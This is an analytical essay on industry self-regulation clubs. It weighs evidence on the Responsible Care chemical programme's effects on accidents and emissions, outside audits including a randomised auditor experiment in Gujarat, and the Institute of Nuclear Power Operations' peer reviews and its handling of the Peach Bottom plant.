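Only one of the six codes covered pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that managers may have given priority to process safety, since Bhopal prompted the programme. They tested this possibility in their second study, which covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital, which employers must report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. The plants had 304 such accidents in 23,780 plant-years.

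Members' plants had more accidents than other plants. To account for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran jointly estimated two equations, one predicting whether a firm joined and the other whether a plant had an accident, allowing unmeasured factors to influence both. They found that firms more likely to join for unmeasured reasons were also more likely to have accidents. On this reading, members were more dangerous to begin with, and the programme made them safer than they would otherwise have been.

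The table gives accidents per 100 plant-years at members' plants. The last three columns come from the model.

| | Recorded | Predicted with the programme | Predicted without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 | −2.99 |
| Accidents related to process safety or the codes | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.60 |

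These figures come from the researchers' presentation slides, and the published article gives the same estimates of 2.99 and 5.75. The first amounts to a 69 percent reduction in accidents. One slide lists 101 fatal accidents and another lists 110, but only 110 fits the rates in the table.

The estimates for all accidents and for process-safety accidents are significant only at the 10 percent level, so a programme with no effect would produce results this strong about one time in ten. The estimate for fatal accidents is not significant.

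The second row of the table also conflicts with the first. Accidents related to process safety or the codes are a subset of all accidents (212 of the 304), so they cannot be more frequent than accidents overall. Yet the model predicts that without the programme, members' plants would have had 6.70 of them per 100 plant-years and only 4.31 accidents in total. The researchers estimated each row separately, and estimates with wide margins of error can contradict each other in this way. The contradiction is a reason not to rely on the 69 percent figure, though it does not prove that the programme had no effect.

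The estimates also depend on the instrument, which is the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that this share has no direct effect on accidents. Plants control the pollutants with equipment such as incinerators, which doesn't prevent falls or burst vessels, and the pollution rules and safety rules are enforced by different agencies. But some hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene, are also highly flammable. If firms that emit a lot of them run more dangerous plants, the method makes the programme look less effective than it was. If the pollution rules lead plants to bring in engineers who also notice other hazards, the method makes the programme look more effective than it was.

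The published article also estimates the effect by matching, which does not need an instrument. This estimate is 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Members' recorded rate was 1.59, which implies that the rate would have been about 2.25 without the programme and that the programme prevented roughly 30 percent of members' accidents. If members were more dangerous in ways that no database records, the true effect was larger.

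Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the savings at $180 million to $800 million a year, with the lower figure based on matching. They multiplied the accidents avoided at 1,037 plants by $26 million, an average for property damage in chemical accidents. Both figures are probably too high, because 1,037 counts every plant that was a member at any time in the fourteen years of data. The average year had only about 570 member plants (7,929 plant-years divided by fourteen).

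Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to later data, from 1995 to 2010, and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other firms caught up. The law gave other firms reason to catch up. OSHA issued a rule on process safety in 1992, and Congress had already amended the Clean Air Act to make firms list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe might happen and write a plan to prevent it. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, observe that Responsible Care has much in common with these requirements. If members had only started earlier, their advantage would have disappeared once everyone had to do the same. The early estimate may also have been partly due to chance.

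### Why safety might improve when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to firms' financial incentives. Preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and legal costs, and they argue that much of it requires only senior managers' attention. Reducing emissions often means rebuilding a process or installing equipment. The law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the register, so a firm might spend a great deal on reducing emissions without saving any money.

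Public attention may work in the same direction. In *Policing Pollution*, a study of the programme in Australia and North America, Gunningham (1994) argues that large chemical companies can improve their image only by improving their conduct, because the public quickly connects an explosion with the company that owns the plant. A steady release of solvent rarely gets as much attention, even though anyone can look it up in the register.

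Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers overlook safety measures that would pay for themselves, and that having to sign a report and answer colleagues' questions draws their attention back. This would explain why firms need a club to pursue safety that is already profitable. In the ten-firm example, a firm gains on its own from any safety programme that costs less than $3 million a year, so a firm that had overlooked one would need only a reminder. Responsible Care could remind firms, but it had no penalty that would make them cut emissions at a loss. This explanation also fits the fading of the effect, since non-members could learn to see the same savings.

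But cutting pollution sometimes saves money too. Moffet and colleagues report that most Canadian members spent less on waste management, clean-up and disposal, and on compensation for injured workers. American emissions nearly halved, and Responsible Care members did no better than other firms, so the cheap reductions may have been just as obvious to firms outside the programme. The explanation also assumes that members had fewer accidents, which rests on one study.

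Researchers could test part of this explanation with existing data. If private savings explain the contrast, members should have done as well as other firms on emissions that the law restricts and worse on those it does not. King and Lenox combined all 246 chemicals into one total. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper describes separate checks for air, water and land, but none that divides the chemicals by whether the law restricts them.

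## Who joins a club and who stays out

A club can inspect and train only its own members, so its effect on an industry depends partly on which firms join. If only the safest firms join, the club has little to improve, and the next disaster will probably happen at a firm outside it. A club that attracts the most dangerous firms could make them much safer, or it could improve their reputations without changing how they operate.

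### Checking a membership list

Researchers test for adverse selection by comparing new members' accident or emission rates before they joined with those of firms that stayed out, adjusting for size and line of business. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care's members were dirtier than other firms, but most were members only because they stayed in their trade association when it made the programme compulsory.

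Nash writes that some firms reportedly left the chemical makers' association when it pressed them to improve. A departure can make a club look safer without making any plant safer. If nine members each have a 1 percent annual chance of a disaster and a tenth has an 8 percent chance, the average is 1.7 percent. When the tenth resigns, the average falls to 1 percent, and the club can report a drop of about 40 percent. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for an improvement by following the same firms throughout, including those that leave.

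To find out whether dangerous firms are missing from a club, a researcher needs an independent list of the whole industry, such as a regulator's register of licences, and the share of the industry's accidents that happen at members. Barnett and King collected newspaper reports of accidents at publicly traded companies with chemical operations. A rough calculation from their published averages suggests that Responsible Care members made up about 15 percent of the companies from 1990 to 2000 but had about 72 percent of the accidents that injured or killed someone. The programme therefore covered most of the danger among these companies. Members were larger, and newspapers may be more likely to report a fire at a well-known company, so the figures do not show that members were more careless.

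Free riding is harder to detect because a firm may stay out of a club and still work on safety. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls such firms "loners". They may be foreign or very visible companies that already have their own systems, or companies that think membership would hurt their image. A free rider also stays out, but does not improve its own record. After Responsible Care began, non-members on average cut their emissions faster than members, so as a group they were not neglecting pollution. Lenox describes the free riders as mostly firms that were small or made few chemicals, and he suspects that the public did not much mind their absence.

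### Why some programmes attract cleaner firms

In 2003 Lenox and Nash tested for adverse selection in four American trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Unlike the less successful programmes, those that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the code.

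Lenox's summary doesn't name the programmes, but the less successful group presumably includes Responsible Care, which had never expelled a member. Nash reports that the chemical distributors' association expelled three companies in 1995 and nine more later, all for refusing to let outsiders check their compliance. A firm that wants to conceal poor compliance gains little by joining an association that enforces outside checks.

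Lenox presents expulsion as a speculative explanation, and four programmes are too few to confirm it. The programmes also differed in other ways. The textile makers' association, for instance, let its members choose whether to adopt its environmental code, and about a third did. Those firms tended to supply clothing companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. A programme like this could attract cleaner firms without expelling anyone. Having cleaner members may also make expulsion more likely, since an association whose members are mostly clean loses little by expelling the rest. A better test would follow one club that began expelling members partway through its history, and compare the firms that joined before and after the change.

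### Who gained from Responsible Care

A club may also benefit firms that never joined, and share prices give some evidence of this. Barnett and King studied 735 companies and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They measured how each accident affected other companies' shares over the next five days.

Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the chemical industry by about 0.3 percent. The loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after Responsible Care began. Barnett and King tested whether investors' fears had simply faded with time since Bhopal, and found no significant effect of time.

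When another company had an accident, members' shares fell no less than non-members' shares, which suggests that investors did not treat membership as a sign of safety. Before the programme, other companies' shares fell about 0.8 percentage points more after an accident at a member of the trade association than after one at a non-member. Once the programme began, this extra loss disappeared, while accidents at non-members hurt other companies about as much as before. Members had therefore paid for a benefit that the whole industry shared, including the firms that contributed nothing.

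These results rest on 30,751 observations, but the sample is closer to 92 independent ones because every company's shares react to the same accident in the same week. Only about four of the accidents happened before Bhopal, and about sixteen happened between Bhopal and the programme. The comparison between accidents at members and non-members is more convincing, because a general change in investors' mood would affect reactions to both.

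Barnett and King think that members reassured the public by communicating with them. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency advice service. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, and they acknowledge that outreach could reassure people however well members performed. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* quotes King calling the programme a success "from a financial perspective". He worries that such programmes may gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public.

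Barnett (2007), in *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush*, reached a different conclusion about who gained. He found that chemical companies' share prices swung more after Bhopal, and that the swings then shrank for Responsible Care members but not for non-members. Both findings can be true, because price swings reflect all the news about a company, not only accidents elsewhere. Members were also larger and more focused on chemicals, so their shares may have settled for reasons other than membership.

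Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) uses ten years of data on the chemical industry to examine why firms take part. The evidence was consistent with firms joining to sustain a programme that helps the whole industry, rather than to gain something only members receive. This agrees with Barnett and King's result but leaves open why firms don't all free ride. Lenox's earlier paper suggests that a few large companies with most of their business in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, gain enough from the industry's reputation to support the programme even while others free ride. Barnett and King also mention that chemical companies buy so much from each other that large ones may be able to press their suppliers to join, but the evidence for this is a few anecdotes.

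### What a firm can do about a shared reputation

King, Lenox and Barnett's chapter covers how firms respond to a reputational commons, in which they share a reputation with their rivals, and Lenox's 2003 paper develops the subject. A firm can work with its rivals to improve the industry, set itself apart from them, lobby the government, or leave the club.

Large firms that bear most of a shared loss benefit from improving together, but other members may shirk. Lenox thinks the best remedy is to expel shirkers, which requires the club to monitor its members and have a procedure for removing them.

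A single firm has difficulty showing that it is safer than its rivals. If a careful company publishes its accident record and its rivals don't, outsiders have nothing to compare it with, and activists may target it because it is the only one they can scrutinise. A club can offer a label that only safe firms earn. According to Barnett and King, this works only if joining is worthwhile for good performers but not for poor ones, a credible auditor checks compliance, and outsiders can reward or punish individual firms, for instance by choosing whom to buy from. Responsible Care had no outside auditor in the 1990s, which may be why membership gave firms no extra protection from their rivals' accidents.

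An association can lobby against regulation more cheaply than its members could separately, and may succeed even if no plant becomes safer. A leading firm may instead ask the government to impose the club's code on all firms. That ends free riding, but the code then becomes ordinary regulation and may drive out smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply.

A firm can also leave the club and free ride. Careful firms may leave because poor performers have made the label worthless. But leaving does not protect a firm's reputation from its former partners' accidents, since the public may still confuse it with them.

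### Strict entry or broad coverage

A strict club protects its reputation by turning away dangerous firms, but that leaves it with no influence over the firms most likely to cause a disaster. If it admits them, it may have to relax its code to keep them. This pressure is especially strong on trade associations because they depend on members' fees. Barnett and King observe that an association may need weak enforcement to attract members but the appearance of enforcement to keep the public's trust.

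Suppose an industry has eight fairly safe firms, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a disaster, and two dangerous ones, each with an 8 percent chance. A strict code halves a firm's risk, and a mild one cuts it by a quarter.

| | Risk at each of the eight | Risk at each of the two | Expected disasters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No club | 1% | 8% | 0.24 |
| Strict club; the two stay out | 0.5% | 8% | 0.20 |
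| Broad club; everyone follows the mild code | 0.75% | 6% | 0.18 |
| Broad club; the two sign but change nothing | 0.75% | 8% | 0.22 |
| Strict club; the two meet the code to get in | 0.5% | 4% | 0.12 |

The two dangerous firms initially account for two-thirds of the risk, so a mild code they follow prevents more disasters than a strict code they avoid. If they sign the mild code but don't follow it, the strict code prevents more. The best result comes from a strict club that dangerous firms badly want to join.

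Exclusion from a club gives firms a reason to improve only if it hurts their business. Nash gives an example from the chemical trade, where Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the distributors that handled their products. Researchers who visited sixteen mid-sized manufacturers found that all of them now audited their carriers, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. A distributor that could lose customers this way has a commercial reason to improve, which is missing for a firm whose customers don't care whether it belongs to a club.

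Broad coverage matters most when an industry's reputation depends on its worst firm, as *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* argues using the example of European chlorine makers. It matters less if the firms that stay out are small and handle little dangerous material, as Lenox believes was true of many non-members in the chemical industry.

Antitrust law also limits how strict a club can be about entry. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky, then chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that firms can use self-regulation to damage rivals they fear they cannot beat in the market. He said courts would not accept a club designed to shut out innovative competitors, but clear and fair procedures help to prevent abuse. A new firm with an unfamiliar technology is a hard case, because a club's members may have good safety reasons to refuse it and may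 also want it to fail.

A club can avoid part of the dilemma by admitting firms that fall short and giving them a deadline to improve. The chemical distributors' association gave companies a year to correct any faults its auditors found, and made them pay for a second audit. By April 2000, three of more than 120 companies had needed one. The low number may mean most distributors were sound, or that the audit was easy to pass.

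### When poor performers join

Adverse selection is not necessarily a failure, because a club that attracts dangerous firms and makes them safer has helped the firms that needed it most. Responsible Care may have done this for accidents, if Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimate is right, but probably not for pollution.

A voluntary scheme can attract the right participants and still achieve nothing. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 33/50, a government programme on toxic chemicals that companies joined by letter. Plants with larger emissions were more likely to take part, and releases of the chemicals fell. But participation was not associated with the fall, which seems to have had other causes. The programme had no checks, so it is not a test of a club that inspects its members.

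To judge whether a club has improved its poor performers, a researcher should compare them with equally poor performers that stayed out, because both groups tend to improve somewhat through regression to the mean.

Admitting poor performers may also reduce the pressure on them from neighbours, courts and regulators, because they gain the club's good name before they have improved. A club could let them use its training and inspections but withhold its label until they pass. Fewer would then join, since the label attracts many of them, but those that did would have a reason to improve.

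## Whether outside auditors and penalties change what members do

Critics of weak clubs usually recommend outside auditors. Responsible Care's American members assessed themselves for about fifteen years before compulsory outside audits began in 2005. Two evaluations of the change found no measurable effect on members' pollution or accidents. In the Indian state of Gujarat, however, researchers ran a randomised experiment that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. The auditors reported more honestly, and the plants then polluted less.

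### From self-assessment to outside audits

The association first tried peer review, beginning in 1996. The reviews covered a company's systems at its headquarters and plants, but not how much the plants emitted. In the campaigners' 1998 telephone survey, only a quarter of plants could supply the required information, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that peer review had not worked as expected. The plants did better than in 1992, but the campaigners called only members, so the surveys cannot show whether peer review contributed to the improvement.

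By 2002, government rules had also expanded to cover 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Outsiders lost interest in the programme, and some companies began to distance themselves from it.

The association's new rules required each company to set up a management system, a documented routine for setting goals, checking progress and correcting faults. An accredited auditing firm then had to examine the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass, and they must renew the certificate every three years. They can choose between two certificates, one of which combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, in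 a single audit.

### Whether the audits reduced pollution

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants, and used instrumental variables to account for firms choosing whether to join. They found no statistically detectable average effect, and the result held when they changed their assumptions.

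Their 2013 draft, which covered 4,169 plants and did not use instruments, had reported a reduction. The table gives the draft's simplest comparison, in average pounds of air emissions per plant per year. The last column comes from an analysis in logarithms, which measures percentage changes and gives less weight to a few very large plants.

| | Before 2005 | From 2005 | Fall in pounds | Fall at a typical plant |
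|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 148,000 | 102,000 | 46,000 | 28% |
| Other plants | 64,000 | 48,000 | 16,000 | 26% |

Members improved by about 30,000 pounds more than other plants, a highly significant difference, but the two groups improved at nearly the same percentage rate. The two measures still conflicted with controls added. The estimated effect was then a reduction of about 49,000 pounds per plant, but the percentage estimate was a 1 percent reduction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 14 percent reduction to a 14 percent increase.

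Members' plants started with more than twice the emissions of other plants. If all plants' emissions were falling by similar percentages anyway, comparing the reductions in pounds makes the auditors look more effective than they were. The published result makes this the more likely explanation.

The draft has nevertheless influenced how people interpret the audits. Li and colleagues cited it in their 2014 paper as evidence that certification had cut pollution. They suggested that outside audits help where a programme is failing but add little where it already works, and they believed this programme already worked for safety. The suggestion may still be right, but the published study of emissions does not support it.

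### Whether the audits reduced accidents

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants belonging to 566 firms from 1996 to 2010. They found no significant effect of certification on accidents, whether or not they accounted for firms choosing to join.

This is weaker evidence against the audits than it sounds. The 2014 version of the study had too few accidents to rule out a large effect in either direction. The published version is unlikely to be much more precise, because it has 10,315 plant-years, fewer than half as many as the 2014 version. The emissions study is more informative because every plant in its data reports emissions each year, while hardly any plant has a serious accident.

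The design of the two studies may also have hidden some benefit. Both drafts count every member as certified from 2005, although companies had until the end of 2007 to pass. They also count all of a certified company's plants, including those that no auditor visited. And a company that knew from 2002 that auditors were coming had three years to prepare, so some of the improvement may have come before 2005, when the studies start looking for it.

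Audits could also improve an association by driving out firms that would fail them. The drafts cannot detect this effect because they exclude firms that left the association between 2001 and 2005. Li and colleagues report that the association refused repeated requests for its membership records, so they assumed that any firm on the list in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed throughout.

Andrew King, whose study with Lenox had found no benefit from the early programme, is more hopeful in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He writes that the association resisted the study at first, then introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping firms that fell short. He thinks these changes had a positive effect, and cites a 2005 article he published with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which reported that members had become more likely to have management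 systems that reduce toxic waste. But compulsory certification began in 2005, so the article's data must predate it and cannot show that the auditors helped, though they may show that members were already improving.

### What a certificate shows

A management-system audit checks whether a company has a routine for setting and pursuing goals, not whether the goals are demanding. A plant could pass by aiming to cut its solvent leaks by 1 percent, measuring them, reaching the target and filing the records, while a neighbour that cut leaks by half but kept no records could fail.

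Some research on ISO 14001, the standard on which the association modelled its own certification, is nevertheless encouraging. A review by Vidovic and colleagues describes two studies as the most systematic, one by Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and the other by Michael Toffel in 2006. Both found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. A 2009 study by Michael Russo found that emissions fell further the longer a plant had been certified. However, the 2005 article by King and his colleagues found that certification was a sign to outsiders that a company was working on its management system, but was not associated with lower emissions.

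Several earlier studies also reported large benefits from ISO 14001, but they relied on questionnaires. In two of them, the managers who judged whether certification had worked were probably the same people who had decided to seek it. Another surveyed only certified firms, so it had no comparison group.

Plants usually choose whether to apply for ISO 14001, whereas Responsible Care imposed certification on every member at once. This may explain why the results differ, since managers who volunteer for an audit may already intend to cut pollution. Toffel and Russo both found that plants that certified early did better than those that certified late, as one would expect if the most committed plants applied first. When an association requires all its members to certify, certification doesn't distinguish the committed members from the reluctant ones.

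### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Audited firms usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract others. An outside auditor had certified the Brumadinho mining dam as stable before it collapsed.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether changing this arrangement changes what auditors report. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly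 $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

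- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

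The engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system and found that its audit reports were unreliable. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors had placed nearly three quarters of their readings just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

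False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution for the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better pay attracting better auditors.

A club that can impose only mild penalties has more reason to pay for honest auditing. In the ten-firm example, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 2. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported only about 35 percent of the readings that were over the limit, and at that rate the penalty would have to exceed 5.7. Under the new system they reported about 86 percent, so a penalty of about 2.3 would be enough.

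Plants under the new system also polluted less. Surveyors measured emissions about six months after the last audits and found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of this came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping the readings because those plants had long records of violations.

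The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which is not a significant change. Most of the reductions seem to have come from plants that started far above the limit and remained above it. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for such plants. Honest reports mattered to plant managers because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

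The researchers cannot say which part of the new system had the largest effect, because they introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but no comparison group received the other changes without it. The researchers also doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, if a plant could still choose its auditor, paying the auditor from a central fund would not stop the plant from looking for a lenient one.

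### Penalties and the regulator

Responsible Care's auditors had much less enforcement power, because the association had never expelled a member for ignoring the code. King considers a direct sanction the most important condition for an effective club, ahead of impartial checks. He thinks successful clubs get around the antitrust limits on sanctions by relying on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. In his 1994 study of American nuclear operators, Joseph Rees likewise attributed INPO's success to the threat of sanctions from the regulator.

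Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to examine when companies keep promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a history of breaking the rules.

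The finding about threats is compatible with the Gujarat experiment, where fear of the regulator probably drove the reductions, because a threat used to obtain a promise differs from a penalty for breaking a rule. A company that signs a code to escape punishment has what it wanted once it signs, whereas a plant that risks disconnection must keep its pollution down for as long as someone is measuring it. The finding about poor compliers is more troubling for clubs, because the firms that most need to change are the least likely to keep their word.

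The evidence for outside audits is strongest when the audited firm neither chooses nor pays the auditor, someone else rechecks the auditor's measurements, and the reports go to an authority that can punish. This evidence comes from a government scheme in one Indian state, but an industry club could adopt much of the design by collecting audit fees centrally, assigning auditors at random and rechecking a sample of their work. The club would also need measurable standards, which Responsible Care's codes mostly lacked, and a regulator willing to act on the reports.

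## How INPO's peer reviews work and what they achieved

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, rates each one from 1 to 5, and shares its reports with the industry's insurer. American reactors have become much more reliable since utilities founded INPO in 1979. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but nobody has measured how much. Its reviews did not prevent the industry's most serious safety failure since then.

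### Why utilities founded it

The accident that damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island in March 1979 hurt every company that owned one. According to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, companies cancelled 100 new plants afterwards, and the United States issued no new licence for 32 years. Rising construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity also contributed. Wallace, a former utility executive, lists human error, equipment and design among the problems at the plant. Industry leaders set up INPO in less than six months, while a presidential commission was still investigating the accident.

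Most of what outsiders know about INPO's procedures comes from two accounts that INPO wrote and the NRC published, one in 2007 and the other as a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO's board consists mainly of its members' chief executives. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders, such as scientists and business executives, reviews its work. Its annual budget is about $110 million, or more than $1 million for each American reactor, and comes mostly from members' dues. Unlike the trade association that runs Responsible Care, INPO does not lobby or promote its industry.

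Wallace writes that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that a review by senior executives ended up giving it more authority.

### How an evaluation works

INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating a full review with a smaller visit. Beforehand, its staff study the plant's data and watch people at work during busy periods, such as a refuelling shutdown.

A full review takes 18 to 25 people. Many come from other utilities, which lend employees to INPO for 18 to 24 months and specialists for short assignments (about 650 specialists in 2025). A maintenance manager from another plant knows how the same job should be done and can take good ideas home. Reviewers could also be lenient, because people from the companies they criticise will review their own plants. INPO's own managers decide the overall rating, which may limit this leniency.

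The team compares the plant with INPO's "performance objectives and criteria", which cover 15 areas, including maintenance, radiation protection and leadership. INPO writes them with the utilities' help, and they are often stricter than the law. Many are broad. For example, one objective required managers to monitor work at their plant and improve its performance. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the reviewer found that managers were not involved enough in daily work and recommended that they spend more time watching operators and maintenance crews, according to papers that the company's then president sent to the NRC (Austin 1988).

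The team also watches control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. At the end, INPO presents the results to the utility's chief executive and often adds impressions too subjective for the written report.

The rating dates from 1983, when INPO added its own judgement of each plant's performance to the indicators it prepared for its annual workshop of chief executives. INPO's board then decided that each chief executive should hear this judgement privately after every evaluation. The judgement later became a number, with 1 meaning excellent and 5 meaning that the plant's safety margin is "substantially reduced".

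Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes chief executives also seeing one another's ratings at their yearly meeting. INPO's own accounts mention only the private conversation. A chief executive can dismiss a bad rating more easily when rivals don't hear it, so an industry group that copies only the private meeting may put much less pressure on its members.

The utility must commit to specific corrections, and the next review team checks whether they worked. INPO returns sooner to plants with low ratings. Since 2014 it has also monitored plants between visits. One person follows about six plants and reports to their managers twice a quarter. If a plant still does not improve, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive and then its board of directors. INPO can also suspend a member, but as of 2007 it had never done so.

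### Training and shared lessons

INPO's staff also review how plants train their operators and technicians, but a separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, decides whether to accredit the training. Five members sit on the board at a time, and no more than two may come from utilities. In 2006 the board renewed the accreditation of 148 of the 160 training programmes it considered and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. Both plants later passed. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way of meeting its training rules.

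Plants must also report operating problems to INPO, which passes the lessons on. In 2007 American plants were filing more than 2,000 reports a year. Members must act on INPO's recommendations, and review teams check that they have. After one plant found damage to a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, others could inspect theirs before any failed. At another plant, a team checking the response to an earlier warning found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically. INPO chose these examples, so they do not show how often the system works.

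### Who sees the results

Members may not share INPO's reports outside their company or use them against competitors, and they avoid citing the reports in lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only when they know criticism will stay private. But this secrecy prevents neighbours, investors and researchers from checking whether INPO's ratings are accurate or whether low-rated plants improve.

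Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities formed collectively, is one outsider that does see the reports, because its members have instructed INPO to show it their evaluations. Wallace writes that a plant's rating affects its coverage as well as its premium, but neither he nor INPO gives the amounts, so it is hard to judge how strong the penalty for a poor rating is.

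INPO says that suspending a utility's membership would limit its ability to buy insurance and significantly affect its continued operation. A utility that resigned would probably face the same difficulty, so INPO's members have a reason to stay that the ten firms in the earlier example lacked.

INPO also has limited dealings with the regulator, the NRC. It encourages plants to let the NRC read their evaluations on site, and NRC staff may watch some reviews if the utility agrees. If INPO discovers a breach that a utility is legally required to report but has not, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. A poor rating alone does not trigger this duty.

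### Peach Bottom

INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about Peach Bottom more than two years before the NRC shut the plant. In December 1984 a review team found that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to confront staff who fell short. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a rating of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after senior managers reacted defensively. The next review, in October 1986, raised the rating to 4.

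The NRC was also pressing Philadelphia Electric. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 after errors by four licensed operators, and that November the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive.

The discovery that closed the plant came from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO. The company had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside the operators and improve their conduct, and they saw operators asleep on duty. They told the company's managers, who did not fix the problem, and then told the NRC. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987, more than a year after INPO had given it the lowest rating. The company's internal investigation collected allegations that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights, and that everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

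Executives were slow to accept that their own management was at fault. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman gave them what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Pate later wrote that the company's chief operating officer had described the hearing as a necessary hurdle. INPO reviewed the plant again that month and rated it 5.

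On January 11, 1988, Pate sent a twelve-page letter to a committee of the company's board. He blamed corporate management, called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29 and resigned within a week, and the chief executive retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert, an activist group, reports both departures in a chronology compiled largely from press reports and links them to INPO's criticism. It also quotes a company spokesman who put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

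INPO correctly identified the management problem at Peach Bottom in 1984, and its letter to the board probably helped to remove the executives responsible. But three years of private warnings to those executives had failed. The threat of a higher insurance premium didn't work either, although NEIL had been entitled to Peach Bottom's evaluations since November 1984. INPO's letter reached the NRC ten months after the shutdown order, so it cannot have prompted the shutdown. An industry body that wants to act before an accident would have to go to a member's directors, or to the regulator, much sooner than INPO did.

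### What has improved since 1980

The table gives INPO's figures for American plants. The share of possible output is the electricity a plant produced as a percentage of what it would have produced by running at full power all year. The 2024 figure uses a slightly different measure, which leaves out losses beyond the plant's control.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible output | 63% | Above 91% | Above 93% |
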